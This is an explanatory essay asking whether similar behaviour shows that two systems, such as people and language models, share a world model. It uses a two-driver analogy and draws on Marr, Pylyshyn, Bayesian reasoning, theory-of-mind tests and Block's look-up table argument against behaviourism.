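# Does similar behaviour show that two systems share a world model?

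## What a world model is and what it means to share one

A world model is whatever in a system captures how its environment is arranged and how that environment changes. Psychologists credit people with such models, engineers build them into robots, and researchers now argue over whether large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word) acquire them. Nobody can observe a world model as directly as an action, so the evidence for one usually comes from performance. In the inference from behaviour, an observer sees two systems do equally well at the same tasks and concludes that they contain similar models. Whether this inference is sound is a question for epistemology and the philosophy of mind, and the answer depends heavily on what "model" and "similar" mean.

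Two delivery drivers serve the same 100 addresses in one town, and both always arrive. Do they share a model of the town? One, the map driver, remembers a street plan and works out each trip from it. The other, the route driver, has memorised, turn by turn, one route for every ordered pair of addresses. That makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 routes, since one-way streets can make the way back different from the way out. You couldn't tell them apart by counting delivered parcels, but their memories are organised differently. If the town gains one more address, the map driver adds a single mark to his plan, while the route driver has to learn 200 new routes.

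### Three senses of "world model"

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, lists several definitions from the literature and says that none is generally agreed on. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, still finds the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since people apply it to video generators, to learned simulators, and even to a policy, the rule that determines an agent's action in each situation, given its goal. To judge whether similar behaviour shows a shared world model, we need to separate three senses of the term, which we can call predictive, structural and behavioural.

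The predictive sense comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and receiving rewards. In reinforcement learning, an environment has a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation P̂ of that function with bounded error, so that |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε. For a driver, the state is the junction he has reached and the direction he faces, the action is a turn, and the function gives the next junction. The map driver's plan supplies this for every street in town. The route driver's memory supplies it at best for the streets on her routes, and her error on any other street may be as high as 1, the maximum.

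This definition doesn't specify the model's format. A list with one line for each junction and turn ("left at the church leads to the bridge") would satisfy it with zero error, although the list looks nothing like a town. But the definition excludes a representation that describes the state of things at one moment without describing what an action would change. Richens and colleagues draw that contrast explicitly.

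In the structural sense, the format of a world model matters. The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul take world models to be homomorphic (structure-preserving) representations of real-world processes. A mapping f from the world to a system's inner states is homomorphic if, whenever a relation R holds between two things a and b, a corresponding relation R* holds between f(a) and f(b). On a street plan, for example, a line joins two marks where a street joins two junctions. The mapping may lose detail, as when several houses share one mark. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Yildirim and Paul also require that the representation capture causes at an abstract level. The later wording that Mitchell quotes adds that it must be "behaviorally efficacious", which would rule out a street plan that nobody uses.

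Yildirim and Paul use this definition to separate two kinds of knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can perform the tasks people set it, and worldly knowledge if it draws on a world model to grasp what its answers are about. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten trials. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered wrongly in eight out of ten. They suggest that such a model may compare how plausible the phrases sound, which works for common wordings and fails for rare ones. Two prompts to a model since surpassed are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a system can answer correctly without the structure that would make its answers reliable.

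*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests for a world model in the structural sense. A language model is given random walks through a made-up world in which fruits are the points of a graph. It counts as having a world model if a linear probe, a simple readout fitted to the model's inner activity, can recover the graph. The paper contrasts such a map with a look-up table of pairwise relations, which is very nearly the contrast between the two drivers. Both terms come from a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which Mitchell explains using the solar system. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, an orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator can also work out what would happen if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A map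 can be accurate without predicting any change, so a system may have a world model in the structural sense but not in the predictive sense.

The behavioural sense is much more permissive. In *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?*, Teoharie (2026) infers similar world models from similar behaviour, and at one point treats a world model as whatever "set of policies and behaviors" lets a system deal successfully with its surroundings. Teoharie adds that, on this reading, the kind of computation behind the success does not matter.

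In this behavioural sense, the inference from behaviour is true almost by definition. Both drivers always arrive, so both have a model, because "model" here means only whatever it takes to arrive. The only remaining uncertainty is the ordinary inductive one about whether the drivers will also arrive on future trips. In the other two senses the inference could be false, and the route driver is at least an apparent counterexample. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without inner representations of it. He may have been wrong, but he was not contradicting himself, as he would have been if having a model just meant behaving successfully. Teoharie also accepts Yildirim and Paul's structural definition in the same paper. Evidence that suffices under the behavioural definition does not automatically suffice under the structural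 one, so any argument that uses both has to justify moving from one to the other.

### What the system computes, by what procedure, and in what material

Defenders of the inference often say that two systems have the same model "implemented differently". Whether this makes sense depends on the level of description. The standard account of levels is by the vision scientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (1982) using a supermarket cash register.

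Marr's top level concerns what a cash register computes and why. It adds, because shoppers expect certain things of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor their division into piles should affect the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those conditions define addition. The next level down concerns how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. Each notation also usually allows several procedures. The bottom level concerns the material that carries out the procedure. A child who adds from right to left and carries digits may be following the same procedure as the cash register, with neurons in place of transistors. Marr thought the levels were only loosely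 coupled, with a wide choice at each.

The two drivers are alike at the top level, since each converts a pair of addresses into a series of turns that ends at the right door, and at the bottom level, since both use a human brain. They differ at the middle level, where he searches a plan and she retrieves a list. "Implemented differently" can therefore mean a difference in material or in procedure, and it is often unclear which is meant.

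Suppose the map driver has a colleague who remembers the same plan but searches backwards from the destination. They use different procedures but have the same model in the structural sense. A navigation device that stores the plan also differs in material, but it still has the same model. To share a model, systems must have representations that preserve the same structure. A drawn plan and a written list of connected junctions can preserve the same connections, though the drawing may also preserve distances that the list omits. Two systems therefore implement the same model differently when they preserve the same structure at Marr's middle level but differ in the procedure that uses it or in the underlying material. Agreement at Marr's top level alone does not guarantee that they preserve the same structure.

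That last point is now disputed in the case of language models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses commentaries by Resnik and by Nair and Phillips, who use Marr's levels to argue that a match with human behaviour at the top level does not by itself justify conclusions about the procedures or the physical material behind human sentence processing. The paper expresses more confidence than these critics that the systems converge, but this is an expectation about what research will find and does not refute their logical point.

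The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn supplied a second pair of terms, for comparing whole systems. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he calls a theory weakly equivalent to a subject if it accounts only for the subject's input–output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the procedure behind that behaviour. By extension, any two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. A computer and a schoolchild may return identical sums, but the computer works in binary with operations that schools don't teach. For strong equivalence, Pylyshyn (1984), in *Computation and Cognition*, also requires that the basic operations match and that nothing the theory treats as a single step contain further steps that involve representations of their own.

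Outputs alone cannot establish this, but other aspects of behaviour, such as response times, offer clues. Pylyshyn describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorised a few letters and then judged whether a new letter was among them. Their answers were unremarkable, but their response times rose in a straight line with the number of memorised letters, equally steeply whether the answer was yes or no. Someone who ran through the list and stopped at a match would on average check half of it before a yes and all of it before a no, so the line for "no" should have been about twice as steep. The equal slopes suggested that people check the whole list every time. We could test the drivers in a similar way. If he has to search for each route and she only recalls one, his answers should take longer when the search is longer, even where the two name identical streets.

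Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, propose an intermediate grade of equivalence. They think Pylyshyn's standard is too demanding for comparing brains with computers and rename it "hard" equivalence. For them, "strong" equivalence means a match on seven features of how a solver works: trial and revision, extension over time, engagement with uncertainty, feedback from the medium, judgement about which problems are worth pursuing, accountability to others, and the way practice changes the practitioner. Their example of a system that falls short is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and often still does so when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not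 use the instructions' meaning.

The proposal gives researchers something to measure in both people and machines, but it doesn't address whether two systems share a world model. Two drivers could learn the town by the same cycle of wrong turns and corrections, match on all seven features, and end up with different models of it. This report therefore continues to use "strong equivalence" in Pylyshyn's sense.

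### Behaving alike, doing equally well, and sharing a part

Two systems behave alike when they give the same responses to the same inputs, mistakes included. They are equally successful when their scores match. Systems that behave alike are therefore equally successful, but systems can also be equally successful while behaving differently. The map driver may cross the bridge where the route driver takes the ring road, and both deliver every parcel. Success guarantees that two systems' outputs agree only when each question has a single right answer and both systems get every question right. Two systems that each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right may fail on entirely different questions, in which case they disagree on 40 of the 100.

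Mistakes often reveal more about how a system works than correct answers do. One child, asked for 52 − 38, takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column and writes 26. Another borrows a ten but forgets to reduce the 5, and writes 24. Pylyshyn cites work by Brown, Burton and others on such errors in children's subtraction. Explaining these seemingly careless errors required a large number of detailed sub-procedures, which the researchers inferred from the errors alone, without timing the children. If two systems make the same odd mistakes, that is better evidence of a shared procedure than shared correct answers are, because any correct procedure would produce the same correct answers.

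Studies of language models often report the weaker kind of match. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) examines surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. Psychologists compute it from a language model's probabilities and compare it with human responses. Different models correlated with the human data about equally well, but important differences remained between models and people, and among the models. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also distinguishes identical outputs from equal benchmark performance, and holds that systems without human-like cognition can produce either.

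Teoharie cites results from BrainBench, a test of predicting the outcomes of neuroscience studies, on which language models averaged 81.4% and human experts 63.4%. Teoharie reads this as a potential sign that the models' world model acts in the same way as the human one. But the two groups' scores differ by 18 points, and even equal scores would not establish that they behaved alike. The results suggest that the models have learned something true about neuroscience, but they don't show whether the models and the experts found the same questions hard.

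Models can also be more or less similar. Zhu points out that different models may represent different components of the world at different levels of abstraction, and Yildirim and Paul expect useful models to be partial, since a full one takes a lot of computation to run. A rough simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but predicting its exact path requires a finer one. Yildirim and Paul also describe work by Ho and colleagues in which a planner represents only the walls of a maze that matter for its route. Two drivers with street plans could likewise agree about the centre of town but differ about the suburbs, or agree about the streets while only one of them knows which are one-way.

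Teoharie claims only this kind of partial sharing for language models, because they acquire what people can learn through language, and nobody learns to ride a bicycle from instructions alone. A study by Xu and colleagues of about 4,442 word concepts fits this pattern. Language models came close to human responses on qualities such as how pleasant a concept is, did worse on sensory qualities, and did worst on qualities that involve movement. These similarities are in responses, and the underlying representations may not overlap in the same places.

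Partial sharing is more plausible than full similarity, but it is also a much easier standard to meet. Even the route driver's lists preserve some of the town's structure, such as the church coming before the bridge on the way from the depot. If any overlap counts, almost any two systems that succeed in the same town share a model of it, so saying that they share one tells us little. The claim is more informative when it specifies which features of the environment both systems capture, and in how much detail. We don't yet have that specification for people and language models. Teoharie concedes that it is unclear how much of a human world model a language model captures, or how anyone should measure it.

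## The argument from similar behaviour to similar world models

Catalin Teoharie, a philosopher at the University of Bucharest, defends the inference from behaviour at length in *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?*, which appeared in the journal *Philosophies* in June 2026. He concludes that language models hold part of the human world model, although nobody designed them to. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

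1. People behave alike because their world models are alike, even though their brains differ in detail.
2. Similar behaviour in similar environments therefore points to similar world models.
3. Language models answer questions much as people do.
4. So language models hold a world model that partly matches ours.

The step from 1 to 2 infers similar models from similar behaviour. Few would dispute the reverse, that similar models produce similar behaviour, but the route driver delivers as reliably as the map driver without having the map driver's street plan. The argument needs a reason to think such cases are rare or impossible.

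The argument also needs an account of how a program that has never seen a tree could acquire a model of a world with trees in it. Teoharie answers that people mostly try to say true things, so their sentences reflect the regularities of the world as people model it, and training on those sentences copies part of the model. He compares this with human learning. Someone who hears that it is raining takes an umbrella without looking outside. A person keeps her world model while asleep, and a person shut in a room can still talk sensibly about the world. These comparisons make it plausible that a system can hold a model without constant contact with what it models, and can receive parts of one second-hand. They are less helpful on whether a system can acquire a whole model second-hand, because the sleeper and the person in the room built theirs earlier, by moving about and acting.

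Teoharie's most extreme case is an android that behaves exactly like a human being. He conjectures that it would have a world model similar to ours. He doesn't defend this in detail, but adopts the hypothesis that "similar behavior is best explained by similar world models". A language model matches people only in what they write, while the android also matches them in tasks like catching a ball and finding the light switch in the dark. Teoharie raises this difficulty himself. If language models had our world model, putting one in an android's body should produce something that behaves like a person, and he agrees that it wouldn't.

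He responds by claiming only a partial overlap, which leaves out movement, the senses and emotionally regulated action. He notes that models trained on images as well as text come closer to people on visual concepts, as one would expect if the gaps come from missing kinds of input. He also concedes that the overlap, which nobody yet knows how to measure, may shrink. By some estimates, language models now produce 30–40% of online content, so future models will learn increasingly from text that no person wrote to describe the world.

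### From free energy to behaviour

To justify running the explanation backwards, Teoharie appeals to the free energy principle, a theory of perception, learning and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. According to the principle, an organism has a generative model p(x, y), which gives the probability that hidden causes x in the world occur together with sensory inputs y. An input is surprising to the degree that the model made it improbable, and its surprise is −ln p(y). Calculating this exactly is usually too hard, since it means adding up every possible hidden cause. The organism instead keeps an approximate belief q(x) about the causes and minimises a quantity called free energy. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues explain the mathematics in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021). In one standard form,

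F = D(q(x) ‖ p(x | y)) − ln p(y),

where D measures how far the belief q lies from the belief that Bayes' rule would give. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

Suppose a driver in fog thinks he is equally likely to be in Church Street or Mill Lane. His model gives a probability of 0.8 of hearing bells in Church Street and 0.2 in Mill Lane. He hears bells. The overall probability of bells was 0.5, so the surprise is ln 2, about 0.69. If he ignores the bells and keeps his belief at 50:50, his free energy is about 0.92. If he changes it to 80:20 in favour of Church Street, the free energy falls to 0.69, and no further change of belief can lower it. He can still act so that his later observations match what he expects. Friston's school calls this combination of revising beliefs through perception and changing the input through action "active inference".

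The principle therefore links an agent's behaviour to its world model. In Teoharie's example, someone who believes her dog is at the door opens the door rather than the closet. He adds that if we knew everything about an agent's behaviour and surroundings, we could in principle infer the structure of its world model.

That last claim goes further than the principle. If agents act to make their model's predictions come true, then agents with the same model in the same situation should act alike, but it doesn't follow that agents who act alike have the same model. In active inference, an agent's goals are part of what it expects. A driver who avoids the bridge may believe it is closed, or may simply expect to take the ring road, as he always does. He makes the same turns either way. More observation might distinguish the two explanations, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

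A more basic problem, which Teoharie acknowledges, is that language models do not operate under the free energy principle. An organism predicts its next sensory input, while a language model predicts its own next word, not what the user will type. Current models also update themselves little during a conversation. And chatbots don't discourage people from talking to them, though that would be the best way to minimise surprise, since silence is the easiest input to predict.

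So we can't use the free energy principle to infer a language model's world model from its behaviour. Teoharie's premise was about systems that fall under the principle and behave alike in similar environments, and he accepts that language models also fail the environmental condition, because they don't inhabit our ecological niche. He replies that they don't need to build a model by active inference, since training transfers one that people have already built. This explains how a language model could have come to share our model, but it isn't evidence that one has. For that, he has to argue that similar models are the best explanation of similar answers, and this argument doesn't use the free energy principle. He also offers evidence from comparisons of language models with brains, but that evidence is independent of the inference from behaviour.

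### Models that organisms use and models that scientists ascribe

Even for organisms, researchers dispute what we can infer from the free energy principle about their internal workings. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish the model that an animal supposedly uses to make sense of its surroundings from the neuroscientist's model of the animal. For instance, researchers may record eye movements and brain activity, then choose the causal model that best balances simplicity with accuracy in predicting the recordings. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this as sound science if researchers keep the two models distinct, but argue that people writing about free energy often confuse them and treat features of the scientist's description as parts of the organism.

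Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. A doctor decides to test it, the hammer strikes, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. A scientist can draw this as a network of probabilities in which the spinal neurons stand between the doctor's intention and the kick. Bruineberg and colleagues think it stretches the mathematics far beyond its purpose to conclude that the neurons infer the doctor's intention from the hammer. Anyone who wants to say that the organism itself carries out the inference needs philosophical premises in addition to the equations.

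The Watt governor raises the same issue. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how a steam engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two balls attached. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close the steam valve, which slows the wheel. The engine runs at a steady speed although nothing in the governor measures that speed and calculates a correction. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, say that an outside observer can describe the governor as *being* a model of its environment, but that it does not *have* a model that it uses. They see the distinction between being and having a model as one of degree, and say we may credit a system with having a model if that hypothesis yields testable predictions that we would not otherwise have made.

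*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an observer can ascribe a model to a system. The theorem concerns an agent coupled to an environment and a set of acceptable joint states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if, from some suitable starting point, the pair stays within that set for ever. An observer can interpret the inner states of any good regulator as beliefs about its environment that update consistently as inputs arrive. This includes simple devices that seem to manage without a model, because the beliefs may be trivial. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, since someone who attributes a different goal to the same machine may attribute different beliefs to it. Virgo and colleagues add that the choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that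 allow it are real features of the system.

Teoharie's conclusion is ambiguous in this way. He may mean that we can describe language models and people as having similar models. That may well be right, but thermostats and governors also have models in that sense. Or he may mean that both use similar models to produce their answers, which is a much more interesting claim, but successful behaviour alone doesn't establish it. He calls world models "neural structures", which suggests that systems use them, but he also says that good behaviour is enough to credit a system with a good world model.

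### How strong is the claim?

Teoharie's wording can be read as making claims of three strengths. On his behavioural definition of a world model, behaviour *constitutes* the model. When he writes that similar behaviours in similar environments "imply" similar models, behaviour *entails* the model, and a single pair of systems that behave alike but have different models would refute this claim. When he calls behaviour a strong indicator of the model, or says that similar models best explain similar behaviour, behaviour is *evidence* for the model. Exceptions do not refute this weakest version, but they affect how strong the evidence is.

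Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much. Let p be the probability, before we look at any behaviour, that two systems have similar models in some specified respect. Let a be the probability that they would match on a test if their models were alike, and u the probability that they would match if their models were unlike. After a match, the probability that the models are alike is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)u).

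Take a = 0.9, so that systems with similar models nearly always match, and start from even odds, p = 0.5. If systems with unlike models would match 30% of the time, a match raises the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If unlike models would match 80% of the time, the result is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53, and the test has taught us almost nothing. The figures are invented, but they show what the conclusion depends on:

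| Probability before the test | After a match, if unlike models match 30% of the time | After a match, if unlike models match 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Defenders of the inference tend to stress a, and they may be right that similar models would produce similar answers. The dispute is about u, which is how often a system with a quite different model, or with nothing that deserves to be called a model, would give the same answers.

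Developers train language models to continue text that people wrote, which gives us a specific reason to think that u is high for these models on many tests. Imagine an apprentice driver who learns the town only from transcripts of the map driver's trips. Because she learns from his trips, she will name the same turns as he does whether she has worked out the street plan or just memorised the transcripts, so we can't tell from the match which she did. Teoharie reports that language models do as well as people on a reverse dictionary task, in which "dried grape" should elicit "raisin". Since pairs like this are common in written text, a system could do well on the task without much of a model of grapes.

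This doesn't make u high on every test. Memory alone is little help with a question that no transcript answers, such as how to get round a road that closed this morning. That is why Teoharie's stronger evidence comes from tasks such as predicting the results of neuroscience experiments, where the system has to extend what it has read to something new. Even then, a low u shows only that the system needs some structure beyond stored answers, not that the structure resembles a person's, since two different models may both extend well to new cases.

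More tests help, but how much they help also depends on u. If unlike models match 30% of the time and the tests are independent, three matches raise the probability of a shared model from 0.5 to 0.96. If unlike models match 80% of the time, it takes 25 matches to reach 0.95. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a single shortcut is enough to pass every test, the later matches add no evidence beyond the first.

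Mismatches also count as evidence. With the 30% figure, a single mismatch lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.13, so a Bayesian should treat the poor match on concepts that involve movement as evidence against similar models in that domain. Teoharie does much the same when he leaves that domain out of his claim. This is reasonable, but he should restrict the claim before seeing the results. If he counts every match as a shared part of the model and every mismatch as a part the system happens to lack, no result could count against his claim.

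### Why the inference is safer between people

Nobody observes another person's mind directly, yet every day we readily infer from other people's behaviour that they have beliefs about the world much like our own. Philosophers call the question of what justifies this inference the problem of other minds. If behaviour is good enough evidence of what people believe, it may seem unfair to reject it for machines.

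But behaviour is only part of our evidence that people have similar world models. Teoharie himself lists four reasons for thinking so: a shared environment, similar brains, similar senses and similar behaviour. Common descent explains why the brains and senses are similar. In Bayesian terms, these reasons together raise the probability before any test. If it starts at 0.9, the uninformative test in the table raises it only to 0.91. The success of the inference between people is therefore little evidence of how well it would work without the shared anatomy. The first premise of Teoharie's argument is also a weaker model for the second, because the human case was never an inference from behaviour alone.

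Even between people, shared anatomy is only partial evidence of a shared world model. It makes it likely that two people perceive depth in a similar way or expect solid objects not to pass through each other, but it is much weaker evidence that what they have learned is similar. The map driver and the route driver have the same kind of brain and still remember their town differently.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro objects that when a machine or an animal does something that would count as intelligent in a person, sceptics often accept the performance but dismiss it as imitation. He wants them to say in advance what evidence would change their view, and to apply the same standard to people. He quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who held that if two related species act similarly in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives.

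De Waal's principle is about *related* species. Drawing a weaker conclusion about a language model than about a chimpanzee from the same behaviour is not a double standard, because the same rule is applied to different priors. The more informative test in the table raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.75, but a prior of 0.1 to only 0.25. Gilestro is right, however, about sceptics who start from zero. They aren't weighing evidence, because if p is 0, the formula gives 0 whatever the system does.

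His cases from animal research also show how a good experiment can make up for a low prior. Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. Tested without the demonstrator, the observers rolled the nearest ball rather than the more distant one they had seen moved. Pure copying would have favoured the distant ball, so the result was informative even though bees have roughly a million neurons and share no recent ancestor with us. It shows that the bees had learned more than the movement they watched, but not that their model of the task is like a person's.

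### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, reject the idea that matching answers are enough, and think researchers should investigate the computation that produces them. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. A person sees an action A and attributes a mental state M to whoever performed it. One claim is that a language model attributes the same M to the same A. A stricter claim is that it gets from A to M by the same function f that people use. The strictest is that f works like a theory, meaning that the thinker has a model of how mental states cause actions and runs it in reverse. Each claim includes the one before it. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about language models comes from people answering different questions.

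According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the disagreement began with Kosinski's reports that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests from child psychology. GPT-4 later solved 75% of his tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The models correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When other researchers changed the story to make the bag transparent, models that had passed before still said that Sam would expect chocolate.

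In the terms of the last calculation, the altered story was a test with a lower u. A system that had only learned to connect labels with beliefs would pass the original version and fail the altered one. But Hu and colleagues warn against interpreting such failures too simply. People also did worse on altered stories when Strachan and colleagues tested them, though not as badly as the models. A wrong answer may come from trouble with the idea of transparency, or with a longer and odder story, rather than from an inability to reason about beliefs. Different behaviour can therefore mislead us about whether two systems share a world model, much as similar behaviour can.

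Hu and colleagues also explain why a test loses its value over time. A program might multiply by looking up answers in a table. Each time someone finds a problem it gets wrong, its owner adds the correct answer. The program's scores rise, but it still doesn't calculate anything. Companies can similarly improve commercial language models by training them on the examples that exposed earlier failures, and outsiders can't check whether they have. Success on a well-known test is then weak evidence, because a system with the wrong computation could pass too. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that no longer change and designing tests around a proposed computation. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a system may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then has to judge scenes in which the character goes through a hole in a wall.

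Teoharie disagrees that a language model would need the same computations as people to have a theory of mind or a human-like world model. He says that different systems can hold the same model in different ways, and that the success of language models demonstrates this.

As a proof, this argument is circular. The success of language models is supposed to show that two very different systems can have the same world model, but that assumes language models have the human one, which is the point in dispute. He also claims that the kind of computation doesn't matter. This is true only if having a world model just means behaving in a certain way, and then he would have nothing to infer from the behaviour.

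His better point is that sharing a computation is a stricter requirement than sharing a world model, as with the two drivers who search one street plan in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues ask about an ability, and it is reasonable to define an ability partly by how a person exercises it. But someone who asks only about a shared world model can allow the procedures to differ. Even people don't always use a single procedure. Hu and colleagues note that people sometimes multiply by recalling the answer.

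Teoharie cannot ignore the computation altogether. To find out whether two drivers share a plan, we have to know whether each has one, which depends on what they store and how they use it. The same goes for Sam and the popcorn. A person and a language model might reason about her in different steps and still both keep track of what she can see, what she has read and what she therefore believes. Or the language model might only have learned that characters in stories tend to believe labels. In either case, it would give the right answer when the bag is opaque, but only in the first case do the person and the language model share a model of Sam.

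## Behaviourism, functionalism and the look-up table objection

A person and a language model may both answer questions about Sam correctly. Whether they share a belief about her depends partly on what a belief is. Behaviourists hold that to have a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who came close to this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), compared mental states with brittleness. A glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, and calling it brittle does not identify anything inside it that causes the shattering. Similarly, a driver knows the way to the station if she would get there when asked. For a behaviourist, two systems with all the same dispositions have the same mind, because their minds could not differ in any other respect. An observer who infers a shared mind from behaviour can then go wrong only by generalising from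 too few responses.

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing suggested that we ask whether a machine could do well at this game instead of asking whether it can think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he claimed only that success in conversation would give us good grounds to credit a machine with intelligence like ours. Many people read him as a behaviourist who defined thought as the ability to pass the test, but that seems to be a stronger claim than he intended.

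Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, which consists of what causes it, what behaviour it causes, and how it interacts with other inner states. Hilary Putnam explained the idea with abstract computing machines. Such a machine has inner states and a rule that gives the output and the next state for each combination of state and input. Engineers could build the same machine from cogs or transistors. David Lewis took the roles from everyday psychology instead. For Lewis, pain is the state that injuries typically cause and that typically makes us wince and want it to stop. Neither account mentions neurons, so an octopus or a Martian could be in pain without a human brain. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisability.

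Under functionalism, therefore, the map driver and a navigation device can share a street plan although they are made of different things, as defenders of the inference from behaviour claim. But matching outputs don't prove that they share one, because a causal role also includes relations among inner states. Suppose both drivers hear that the bridge has closed, and that a third of all routes cross it. The map driver crosses out one line on his plan, and every route he works out afterwards avoids the bridge. The route driver has to relearn 3,300 routes. They made the same deliveries before the news, but their knowledge of the bridge was connected differently to the rest of what they knew. Teoharie's claim that the kind of computation doesn't matter thus goes beyond functionalism, which implies only that the material doesn't matter.

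Daniel Dennett's view lies between behaviourism and functionalism. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), class him as an interpretationist, who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and they best explain it. On this view, the system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Dennett agrees with behaviourists in not requiring a separate inner state for each belief, but he defines beliefs and desires together rather than one at a time, as functionalists do. He also denies that beliefs and desires are convenient fictions. According to his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", a pattern in behaviour is real if someone who spots it can describe the behaviour more briefly than by listing all of it.

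On an ordinary day, an observer can predict what both drivers will do by assuming that they want to reach the bakery and believe that the bridge leads there. When the bridge closes, the observer expects both to take the next best way round, but is wrong about the route driver. Dennett can therefore say that the drivers believe different things, but only because they would behave differently when the bridge closes. He could not say this if the route driver had also memorised a response to every closure. Ned Block based his case against behaviourism on a machine that uses stored responses in this way.

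### Block's machine

When Block published *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981, most philosophers thought behaviourism was already dead. The paper reviews three standard objections. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a desire leads someone to do depends on her other mental states. A woman who wants an ice cream won't take the cone if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, so nobody can define the desire by behaviour alone. Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but never show it, and others could pretend to feel pain when they don't. Finally, a paralysed person can be in pain without being disposed to do anything.

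Block noticed that these objections leave one behaviourist claim standing. A person can fake pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could fake intelligence perfectly in any conversation. He strengthened the claim before attacking it. He replaced the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, which a paralysed person keeps, as does someone who chooses to play dumb. He also dropped Turing's judge, since people are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning "you" into "I", and Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. On the revised definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Block granted, for the sake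 of argument, that behaviourists could define "sensible" without circularity.

Block's counterexample is a machine for conversations of up to an hour. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. A large team of programmers picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and records these strings on tape. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour ends. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

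If the programmers have done their job, the machine has the capacity the definition requires. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. He compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies but only passes on the answers of a person who hears the questions, so it has no capacity of its own to reply. The programmers never hear the judge, so the capacity belongs to the machine, which makes it a counterexample to the definition.

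Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He doesn't require that processing to be like ours. If we met Martians whose journals we read and whose films we enjoyed, and then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. On his view, at least one way of producing the right replies isn't intelligent, but many others may be. Block admits that he can't say what the look-up table machine lacks beyond a certain "richness" of processing. He thinks he doesn't need to, just as someone could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive without having a better one.

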